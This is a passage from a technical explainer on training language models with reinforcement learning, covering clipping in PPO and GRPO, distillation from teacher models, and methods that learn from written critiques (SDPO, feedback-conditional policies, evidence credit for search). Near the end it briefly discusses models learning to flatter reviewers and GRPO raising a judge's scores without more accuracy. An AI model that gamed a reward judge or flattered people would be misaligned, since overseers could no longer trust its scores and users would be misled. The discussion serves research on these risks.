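The gains from plausible mistakes are only 0.2 to 0.6 points, much less than the 2.03% improvement in the paper's abstract, but every other way of using wrong answers lowered the average on all three models. Ordinary wrong answers mostly contained obvious logical errors. The plausible ones more often applied a false fact or theorem within otherwise coherent reasoning, so a model had to learn more to tell them from right solutions.

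### Old attempts and limits on updates

When a model learns from fresh attempts, it receives fewer penalties for a mistake as that mistake becomes rare. If training keeps reusing old attempts, it can penalize the mistake long after the model has stopped making it. Each further penalty shifts probability to other outputs for no benefit.

PPO and GRPO counter this by using the ratio of a token's current probability to its probability when the model wrote the attempt. They scale each update by this ratio and limit updates with a rule called clipping. With the usual limits of 0.8 and 1.2, clipping stops updates from raising the probability of a token in a right attempt once its ratio passes 1.2, and from lowering the probability of a token in a wrong attempt once its ratio falls below 0.8.

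The rule affects tokens unevenly. A limit of 1.2 lets a token with a 50% probability rise to 60% before the updates stop, but one with a 1% probability can rise only to 1.2%. This holds back rare but correct ideas, so DAPO raises the upper limit. The rule also sets no upper limit for tokens in wrong attempts. If such a token has become five times as likely since the model wrote the attempt, its penalty is five times as strong, so one outdated mistake can dominate an update.

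The advice about weights is reversed for old data. Zhu and colleagues, who trained on recent attempts, did better by weakening the signal from right answers. Feng and colleagues cite Arnal and colleagues (2025), who found that weakening the signal from wrong answers can help when the attempts did not come from the current model.

In practice, even new attempts don't exactly match the model being trained, because developers usually generate text with one program and train with another, and the two compute slightly different probabilities for the same token. Tang and colleagues found that training on wrong answers widens this gap and that heavier penalties widen it further, which can make training unstable, so their method gradually reduces the extra weight.

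### When a teacher model gives the feedback

Large penalties are also a problem when a smaller student model learns from a stronger teacher. In on-policy distillation, the student writes a solution and the teacher scores every token. The reward for a token is

ln(teacher's probability / student's probability)

A token's score is positive if the teacher assigns the token a higher probability than the student does, and negative if it assigns a lower one. The formula treats the two models symmetrically, but only tokens generated by the student are scored.

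If the student gives a token a probability of 50%, the reward is ln 2, or 0.69, when the teacher gives it 100%, and −10.8 when the teacher gives it 0.001%. Large rewards are possible only for tokens the student rarely writes. A reward of 4.6 requires the teacher's probability to be 100 times the student's, and since the teacher's probabilities add up to 100%, the student can write such tokens at most 1% of the time. Penalties have no such limit, because the student can give a probability near 100% to a token whose probability under the teacher is near zero.

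*Teacher-Guided Policy Optimization for On-Policy Reasoning Distillation under Large Policy Divergence* (Liu, Jiao and colleagues, 2026) tested this with a 1.5-billion-parameter student from the Qwen2.5-Math family. With a larger teacher from the same family, training was stable. With Qwen3-30B-A3B, a stronger teacher that reasons in a different style, training broke down within about 100 steps. The student's scores fell, its answers kept getting longer, and the size of the updates spiked.

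To fix this, the program looks up the teacher's most likely next token at each point in the student's own text and trains the student to make that token more likely. The method combines this training with GRPO and reduces the teacher's influence to zero by step 200. The table gives average scores for a 7-billion-parameter student with the Qwen3 teacher.

| Training | Mathematics | Other reasoning |
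|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 19.0 | 15.4 |
| Teacher's scores only | 25.7 | 18.4 |
| GRPO and the teacher's scores | 41.7 | 53.6 |
| GRPO without a teacher | 43.4 | 52.1 |
| GRPO and the teacher's preferred tokens | 45.6 | 56.8 |

In mathematics, adding the teacher's scores to GRPO made the student perform worse than GRPO alone, while adding the teacher's preferred tokens made it perform better. Unlike a penalty, a preferred token identifies a good alternative. Liu and colleagues found no consistent benefit from showing the student more of the teacher's top tokens, such as the top 5 or top 100.

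Combining GRPO with the teacher's scores also failed when the teacher came from the student's own model family, although each method worked by itself. The mismatch between the two models is therefore not the whole explanation.

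## Feedback in words

A teacher model's preferred token shows a student model what to write instead, which a reward of 0 or 1 cannot do. Written feedback can also do this, and it often already exists. For example, when a program crashes, the computer prints an error message, but developers who train a model only on whether its code passed the tests don't use that message.

### How much a mark or a message conveys

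Information theory measures in bits how much a message reduces uncertainty. One bit settles a question that has two equally likely answers. If a model solves a problem with probability p, a right-or-wrong mark carries an average of

H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

bits per rollout.

| Success rate | Bits per rollout |
|---|---|
| 50% | 1 |
| 25% | 0.81 |
| 12.5% | 0.54 |
| 1% | 0.08 |

At a success rate of 1%, the marks for a hundred attempts carry only about 8 bits of information in total, because nearly all of them are predictably "wrong".

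One remedy is to make success less rare. In *Rollout Pass-Rate Control*, Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) start the model partway through an earlier successful attempt on problems it mostly fails, and partway through a failed attempt on problems it mostly solves. This keeps the success rate closer to 50%. On a software engineering test, a 14-billion-parameter model reached the ordinary method's best score in half the time, without richer feedback.

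An error message can carry more information per attempt than a pass/fail mark. *Reinforcement Learning via Self-Distillation* (Hübotter, Lübeck and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a message that reports a division by zero on line 73 and shows the input that caused it. If a mistake is equally likely to be on any of 100 lines, identifying the right one conveys log₂ 100, or about 6.6 bits. Pass/fail marks would take about 80 attempts to convey as much at a 1% success rate, although the line that crashes isn't always the line with the mistake.

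Turning verbal feedback into a score loses some of its information. For example, "redundant but correct" and "compact but has many typos" might both become 0.8 (Luo, Liu and colleagues, 2025, *Language Models Can Learn from Verbal Feedback Without Scalar Rewards*).

A learner doesn't necessarily use all the information in its feedback. Eight "wrong" marks in a row are evidence that a problem is hard, yet GRPO learns nothing from them. A model can also fail to learn from a long critique, so experiments have to show that it learned from the critique's content.

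The simplest way to use a critique is to put it in the prompt and have the model revise its answer. *More Than a Score* (2026) distinguishes these methods, which leave the model's parameters unchanged, from methods that train on the feedback. Without training, the model needs a new critique for every new answer.

### Learning from a second answer

Song, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding the Capabilities of Reinforcement Learning via Text Feedback*, train a model to do without the critique. Their program repeats these steps:

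1. The model answers a question.
2. A second model, the critic, writes a critique of the answer.
3. The model reads the question, its first answer and the critique, and answers again.
4. An automatic check or a judge model gives each answer a reward.

If ordinary reinforcement learning maximized the sum of the two rewards, the model might only get better at using critiques. But most users want a good first answer and supply no critique.

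The first of the paper's two methods trains the model to give the second answer in response to the question alone:

θ ← θ + α (R₂ − b₁) ∇ ln π(second answer | question)

R₂ is the reward for the second answer, and the baseline b₁ is the average reward of the group's first answers. Suppose two of eight first answers are right, and after the critiques all eight second answers are right. If the baseline were the average reward of the second answers, as in GRPO, every advantage would be 0 and the model would learn nothing from them. With b₁ = 0.25, each second answer has an advantage of +0.75.

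To avoid bias, each update should also correct for how unlikely the model was to write that answer without the critique. These corrections vary greatly for long answers, and training was more stable without them, so Song and colleagues left them out and accepted a small bias.

The second method uses ordinary reinforcement learning on both answers and also trains the model to predict the critique from the question and its own answer. Every failure then gives the model a passage of text to learn from. With rewards alone, a model with success rate p needs on the order of 1/p attempts to estimate reliably how to improve, or about a hundred if p is 1%.

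The learner was Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and the critic was a Qwen3 model with 235 billion parameters. The table gives results for first answers, which the learner produces from the question alone. Knights and Knaves puzzles involve people who always lie or always tell the truth, and MATH500 is a set of 500 competition problems.

| Task | Starting model | GRPO, one answer | GRPO, two answers with critiques | Learning the second answer | Predicting the critique |
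|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knights and Knaves | 5.8% | 37.3% | 35.2% | 80.2% | 88.0% |
| Binary Matrix puzzles | 0.1% | 12.5% | 95.0% | 97.6% | 97.8% |
| Shortest Path puzzles | 3.4% | 38.5% | 38.4% | 83.0% | 90.5% |
| MATH500 | 37.6% | 55.8% | 57.8% | 59.8% | 63.6% |
| Story writing (out of 10) | 4.20 | 6.83 | 6.41 | 8.80 | 8.40 |

The gains were largest on two of the puzzles, where the training and test questions are very similar. On MATH500 they were 2 to 6 points. Song and colleagues conclude that simply adding critiques to GRPO does little to improve first answers. Most results in the table fit this conclusion, but on the Binary Matrix puzzles adding critiques raised accuracy from 12.5% to 95%.

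To test whether the content of the critiques mattered, the researchers replaced each critique with a sentence saying only whether the answer was correct. The model that learned from second answers then did clearly worse, so the benefit did not come only from having another try.

Some of it may have come from the critic's own knowledge, because the critic was about 30 times the learner's size. Repeating the experiment with a critic no larger than the learner would show how much.

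A model that has learned to predict critiques can also critique its own answers at inference time. This improved its answers further, but the gains leveled off after a few rounds.

### The same model as teacher

The method of Hübotter and colleagues, called SDPO (Self-Distillation Policy Optimization), needs no separate critic. In one of their examples, a user asks for a function that returns all numbers from 1 to n. The model's code includes n, and the feedback is "Don't include n." The program then works as follows:

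1. It puts the feedback in the model's prompt. If another attempt at the same question succeeded, it adds that attempt as a sample solution.
2. With this prompt, the model recomputes the probability of every token in its original attempt. It writes nothing new.
3. Training moves the probabilities the model gives without the feedback toward those it gives with the feedback.

The score for each token is the logarithm of the ratio of the teacher's probability to the student's, as in distillation from a larger teacher. Here the teacher is the same model as the student, but with the feedback in its prompt.

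Suppose the model originally gave "+ 1" a probability of 90% at the crucial point and a closing bracket 8%, and the feedback changes these to 10% and 85%. Then "+ 1" scores −2.2 and the bracket scores +2.4, while tokens that the feedback doesn't affect score about 0. SDPO scores the 100 most likely tokens at each position, so it can both locate a mistake and raise the probability of a replacement, whereas a single penalty for the whole attempt does neither. When the model is used after training, it receives only the question, without feedback.

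Hübotter and colleagues tested SDPO on 131 programming problems from LiveCodeBench v6. SDPO raised an 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model's score from 27.9% to 48.8%, while GRPO raised it to 41.2%. On science questions and tool use, where the only feedback was other successful attempts, SDPO averaged 70.2% and GRPO 66.6%.

They also averaged the scores for all tokens into one number per attempt, which removes the detail about where the mistake was. This version did worse than full SDPO but beat GRPO, so the richer feedback helped even when reduced to a single number.

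That feedback included sample solutions as well as error messages. In a shorter comparison, SDPO reached 39.9% with error messages alone, which was no better than GRPO. It reached 42.6% with sample solutions alone and 48.3% with both.

### Results on new problems

A more serious weakness of the programming results is that the evaluation used the same 131 problems as the training. SDPO trained with half of the unit tests, and the evaluation used all of them. Adhinarta, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Does self-distillation improve reasoning?*, divided the problems into two halves and trained on only one half. The table gives the percentage-point change in accuracy after 200 training steps.

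| Model | SDPO, training problems with new tests | SDPO, new problems | GRPO, new problems |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | +18.4 | −2.5 | +3.7 |
| Qwen3-14B | +17.2 | −0.5 | +4.9 |
| Olmo-3-7B-Instruct | +16.7 | −9.9 | +2.6 |

SDPO had learned the problems it trained on, but this did not help it solve other problems. On the two Qwen3 models, GRPO overtook it even on the training problems after about 160 steps, twice as long as the original comparison. In science, SDPO and GRPO reached similar accuracy in the subject they trained on, except in chemistry, where SDPO did better. But SDPO lowered average accuracy in the other areas by 7 to 17 points, while GRPO raised it slightly.

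In *Why Does Self-Distillation (Sometimes) Degrade the Reasoning Capability of LLMs?*, Kim, Luo and colleagues (2026) offer an explanation based on a reasoning model's answers to 100 mathematics problems, with and without the solution in its prompt. Without the solution, the model wrote about 13,000 tokens per answer and used words such as "wait" and "maybe" 183 times. With the solution, it wrote 1,900 tokens and used such words 9 times. A student model that imitates the shorter, more confident answers learns to sound sure of things it has no way of knowing, and stops checking its work.

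To test this, they trained one copy of the model on 800 correct answers written without the solution and another on 800 written with it. Accuracy on AIME 2024, a competition test, fell from 54.8% to 51.0% for the first copy and to 20.2% for the second. Performance also fell when they penalized ten words that express doubt during ordinary GRPO training, though less than with SDPO. *Rethinking On-Policy Self-Distillation for Thinking Models* (2026) also reports that such token-by-token feedback can damage the search for alternatives that long reasoning depends on.

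SDPO's results also depend on how varied the training problems are. With up to 128 mathematics problems, it learned quickly and its answers became much shorter. With 512, it fell behind GRPO even on the problems it was trained on. A model can do without words of doubt in a narrow, repetitive task, but it performs worse without them on unfamiliar problems.

Adhinarta and colleagues also examined a related method, OPSD (On-Policy Self-Distillation), in which the teacher is given a reference solution to each mathematics problem. In the main comparison, the teacher could also reason at length before answering, while the student practiced answering directly. The students averaged 65.0% on three competition tests, up from 63.1%. Students averaged 65.1% when the teacher was given the solution to a different problem, and 65.3% when it was given no solution. The students apparently used none of the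 information in the solutions.

SDPO may still be useful when the aim is to solve one particular problem, because poor transfer to other problems doesn't matter then. Hübotter and colleagues ran it separately on nine programming problems where nearly every attempt fails. Within 2,750 attempts, it found a solution 53.2% of the time, compared with 41.5% for repeated independent attempts and 35.6% for a conversation that kept earlier feedback in the prompt.

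### Asking for the answer that draws praise

Luo and colleagues use feedback in a different way, as a description of the answer that drew it. Their method, the feedback-conditional policy, has two stages:

1. The model answers many questions, and a reviewer comments on each answer. The program puts the comment in front of the question and trains the model to reproduce the answer that drew it.
2. The program puts a phrase of praise in front of each question and collects new answers. The reviewer comments on these, and training continues with the actual comments in place of the requested praise.

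If the model prompts itself for a "correct and clear" answer and the reviewer calls the result incoherent, training uses the answer as an example of an incoherent one. The method never subtracts criticism from praise, and it can use bad answers as well as good ones.

With enough data, the first stage approaches Bayes' rule:

P(answer | question, comment) ∝ π_ref(answer | question) × P(comment | question, answer)

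Here π_ref is the model before training. Suppose it writes a good answer 20% of the time and a bad one 80% of the time, and the reviewer says "correct and clear" about 90% of the good answers and 10% of the bad ones. The products are 0.2 × 0.9 = 0.18 for the good answer and 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.08 for the bad one. When the prompt contains "correct and clear", the trained model should give the good answer with probability 0.18 / (0.18 + 0.08), or about 69%.

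The researchers trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model, with OpenAI's GPT-5-nano as the reviewer. GPT-5-nano also supplied the numerical scores for GRPO, so both methods used feedback from the same model.

| Training | Mathematics, five tests | General reasoning, three tests |
|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 27.0% | 38.7% |
| Imitating right answers only | 30.4% | 44.6% |
| Feedback-conditional, first stage | 28.8% | 43.5% |
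| GRPO | 38.4% | 43.9% |
| Imitating right answers, then GRPO | 37.1% | 47.5% |
| Feedback-conditional, both stages | 38.7% | 47.8% |

The full method performed about as well as the best numerical method in each column. A lead of 0.3 points is too small to count as an advantage.

When the model is in use, a phrase of praise comes before every question. After the first stage of training, the model solved 68.5% of MATH500 when the phrase described a good answer and 17.1% when it described a bad one. The starting model solved 63.8%, so learning from bad answers had not made the model's best answers worse.

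In the second stage, when the requested praise included "concise", the model wrote shorter answers, the reviewer praised them for being concise, and the answers became even shorter in the next round. After the researchers removed comments about length, the answers grew steadily longer, as they do under GRPO.

Comments in the style of ordinary users ("That looks right to me") also worked, although the model scored 2.5 points lower in mathematics than it did with comments in the style of a professional reviewer. This is encouraging because casual comments are plentiful, but GPT-5-nano wrote both kinds of comment here.

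### Checklists and credit for single steps

*The Rise of Verbal Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a survey, orders methods by how much they compress feedback, from full critiques to a single number. Many forms fall in between, such as scores for individual steps.

A written checklist, or rubric, is one form of feedback in words. The items for a summary might be that it states the main finding, gets the figures right, mentions the limitations and stays under 200 words. Four yes-or-no answers carry up to 4 bits. Adding them up leaves at most about 2 bits if each answer is independently as likely to be yes as no. A total of 3, for example, doesn't show which item failed. *EnGRICH* (2026) makes a similar criticism of several methods that turn human critiques into overall scores.

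A program can avoid this loss by attaching each score to the part of the answer it concerns. In *Beyond Outcome Rewards*, Huang, Hou and colleagues (2026) tested how much this matters with a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model that answers questions by searching Wikipedia. One question is which dynasty the father of Burma's monarch from 1171 to 1174 belonged to. The model has to identify the monarch, then his father, then the father's dynasty.

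To give credit for finding only some of the facts, the researchers built 14,000 training questions with a record of the passages that each one requires, so that a program could measure what share of the evidence each search added. They used this measure in two ways:

- **Added to the reward.** The attempt's total reward rises by a quarter of the share of evidence it found. Every step in the attempt then gets the same advantage, including searches that found nothing.
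- **Credited to the search.** The program compares the attempts at the same question, one search at a time. A search that found more new evidence than average gets extra credit, and one that found less gets a penalty. This applies only to the words of that search query.

The table gives average F1 scores on seven sets of questions. F1 measures how much the words in the model's answer overlap with those in the reference answer.

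| Training | F1 |
|---|---|
| Final answer only | 51.25 |
| Evidence added to the reward | 52.64 |
| Evidence credited to the search | 54.34 |
| Evidence credited to searches, but shuffled between attempts | 52.22 |

Adding the evidence to the reward helped, but crediting the search that found it more than doubled the gain. Shuffling the credit left the total unchanged but removed about two thirds of the gain, which is good evidence that the benefit depends on crediting the right search.

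A stricter measure counted a fact only after the model had also found the facts it depends on. It lowered the score for local credit to 52.96 but made almost no difference when the program added evidence to the reward. A more careful measure of progress is therefore not always a better training signal.

Huang and colleagues did not equalize update strength across the two main versions, so larger updates may explain part of the difference. The trained model also found more of the evidence each question required (32%, up from 27.5%) but did not clearly get better at using it. Huang and colleagues cite an earlier study in which rewarding intermediate searches brought only limited gains.

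### Bad critiques, cost and the need for a score

A critique can be wrong, and *The Rise of Verbal Reinforcement Learning* warns that a model trained on critiques may learn to follow them indiscriminately. Hübotter and colleagues acknowledge that SDPO may fail when feedback is misleading. SDPO also depends on how well the model understands the feedback, and it did worse than GRPO with a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model.

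Flattery is a particular danger for a feedback-conditional policy. If reviewers praise answers that agree with them, as ChatGPT's users sometimes did, conditioning the policy on praise will make it agree with them. Luo and colleagues assume honest feedback. They see signs that their method is harder to exploit than GRPO, because GRPO earned higher scores from the reviewer without being more accurate. This evidence is weak, since GRPO's accuracy was also no worse than their method's.

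One safeguard is to check the result of following a critique. *EnGRICH* describes MulFeRL, a method that collects written feedback on failed attempts but rewards only progress that an automatic check confirms. A wrong critique should then waste an attempt without teaching the model a mistake.

These methods differ widely in the computation and labor they need. SDPO adds little computation, because recomputing probabilities is much faster than generating new text. Song and colleagues' method requires a critique from a large model and a second answer, and Huang and colleagues had to build questions with annotated evidence. Critiques from human experts would cost far more than any of these.

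Methods that learn from feedback in words also still use scalar scores. Song and colleagues use a reward to decide which second answers to learn from. The feedback-conditional policy doesn't maximize a score during training, but its designers used correctness to select the first answers and GPT-5-nano's scores to choose the phrases of praise. They also prove that, for any fixed phrase, the ideal policy maximizes a scalar reward minus a penalty for moving away from the original model. The reward is the logarithm of the probability of drawing that phrase. In the example above, the good answer has a reward of ln 0.9, or about −0.1, and the bad one has a reward of ln 0.1, or about −2.3.

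SDPO relies least on the scalar reward, because it trains the model to match its own judgment after reading the feedback, whether or not this raises the success rate. Adhinarta and colleagues compared the directions of SDPO's and GRPO's updates with the direction that would most improve success on new programming problems, using a scale from −1 (opposite) to +1 (identical). On Qwen3-8B, GRPO's updates scored +0.12 and SDPO's scored −0.17, so a small step of SDPO training should make that model slightly worse at new problems. On the two other models, SDPO's score was slightly positive but lower than GRPO's.
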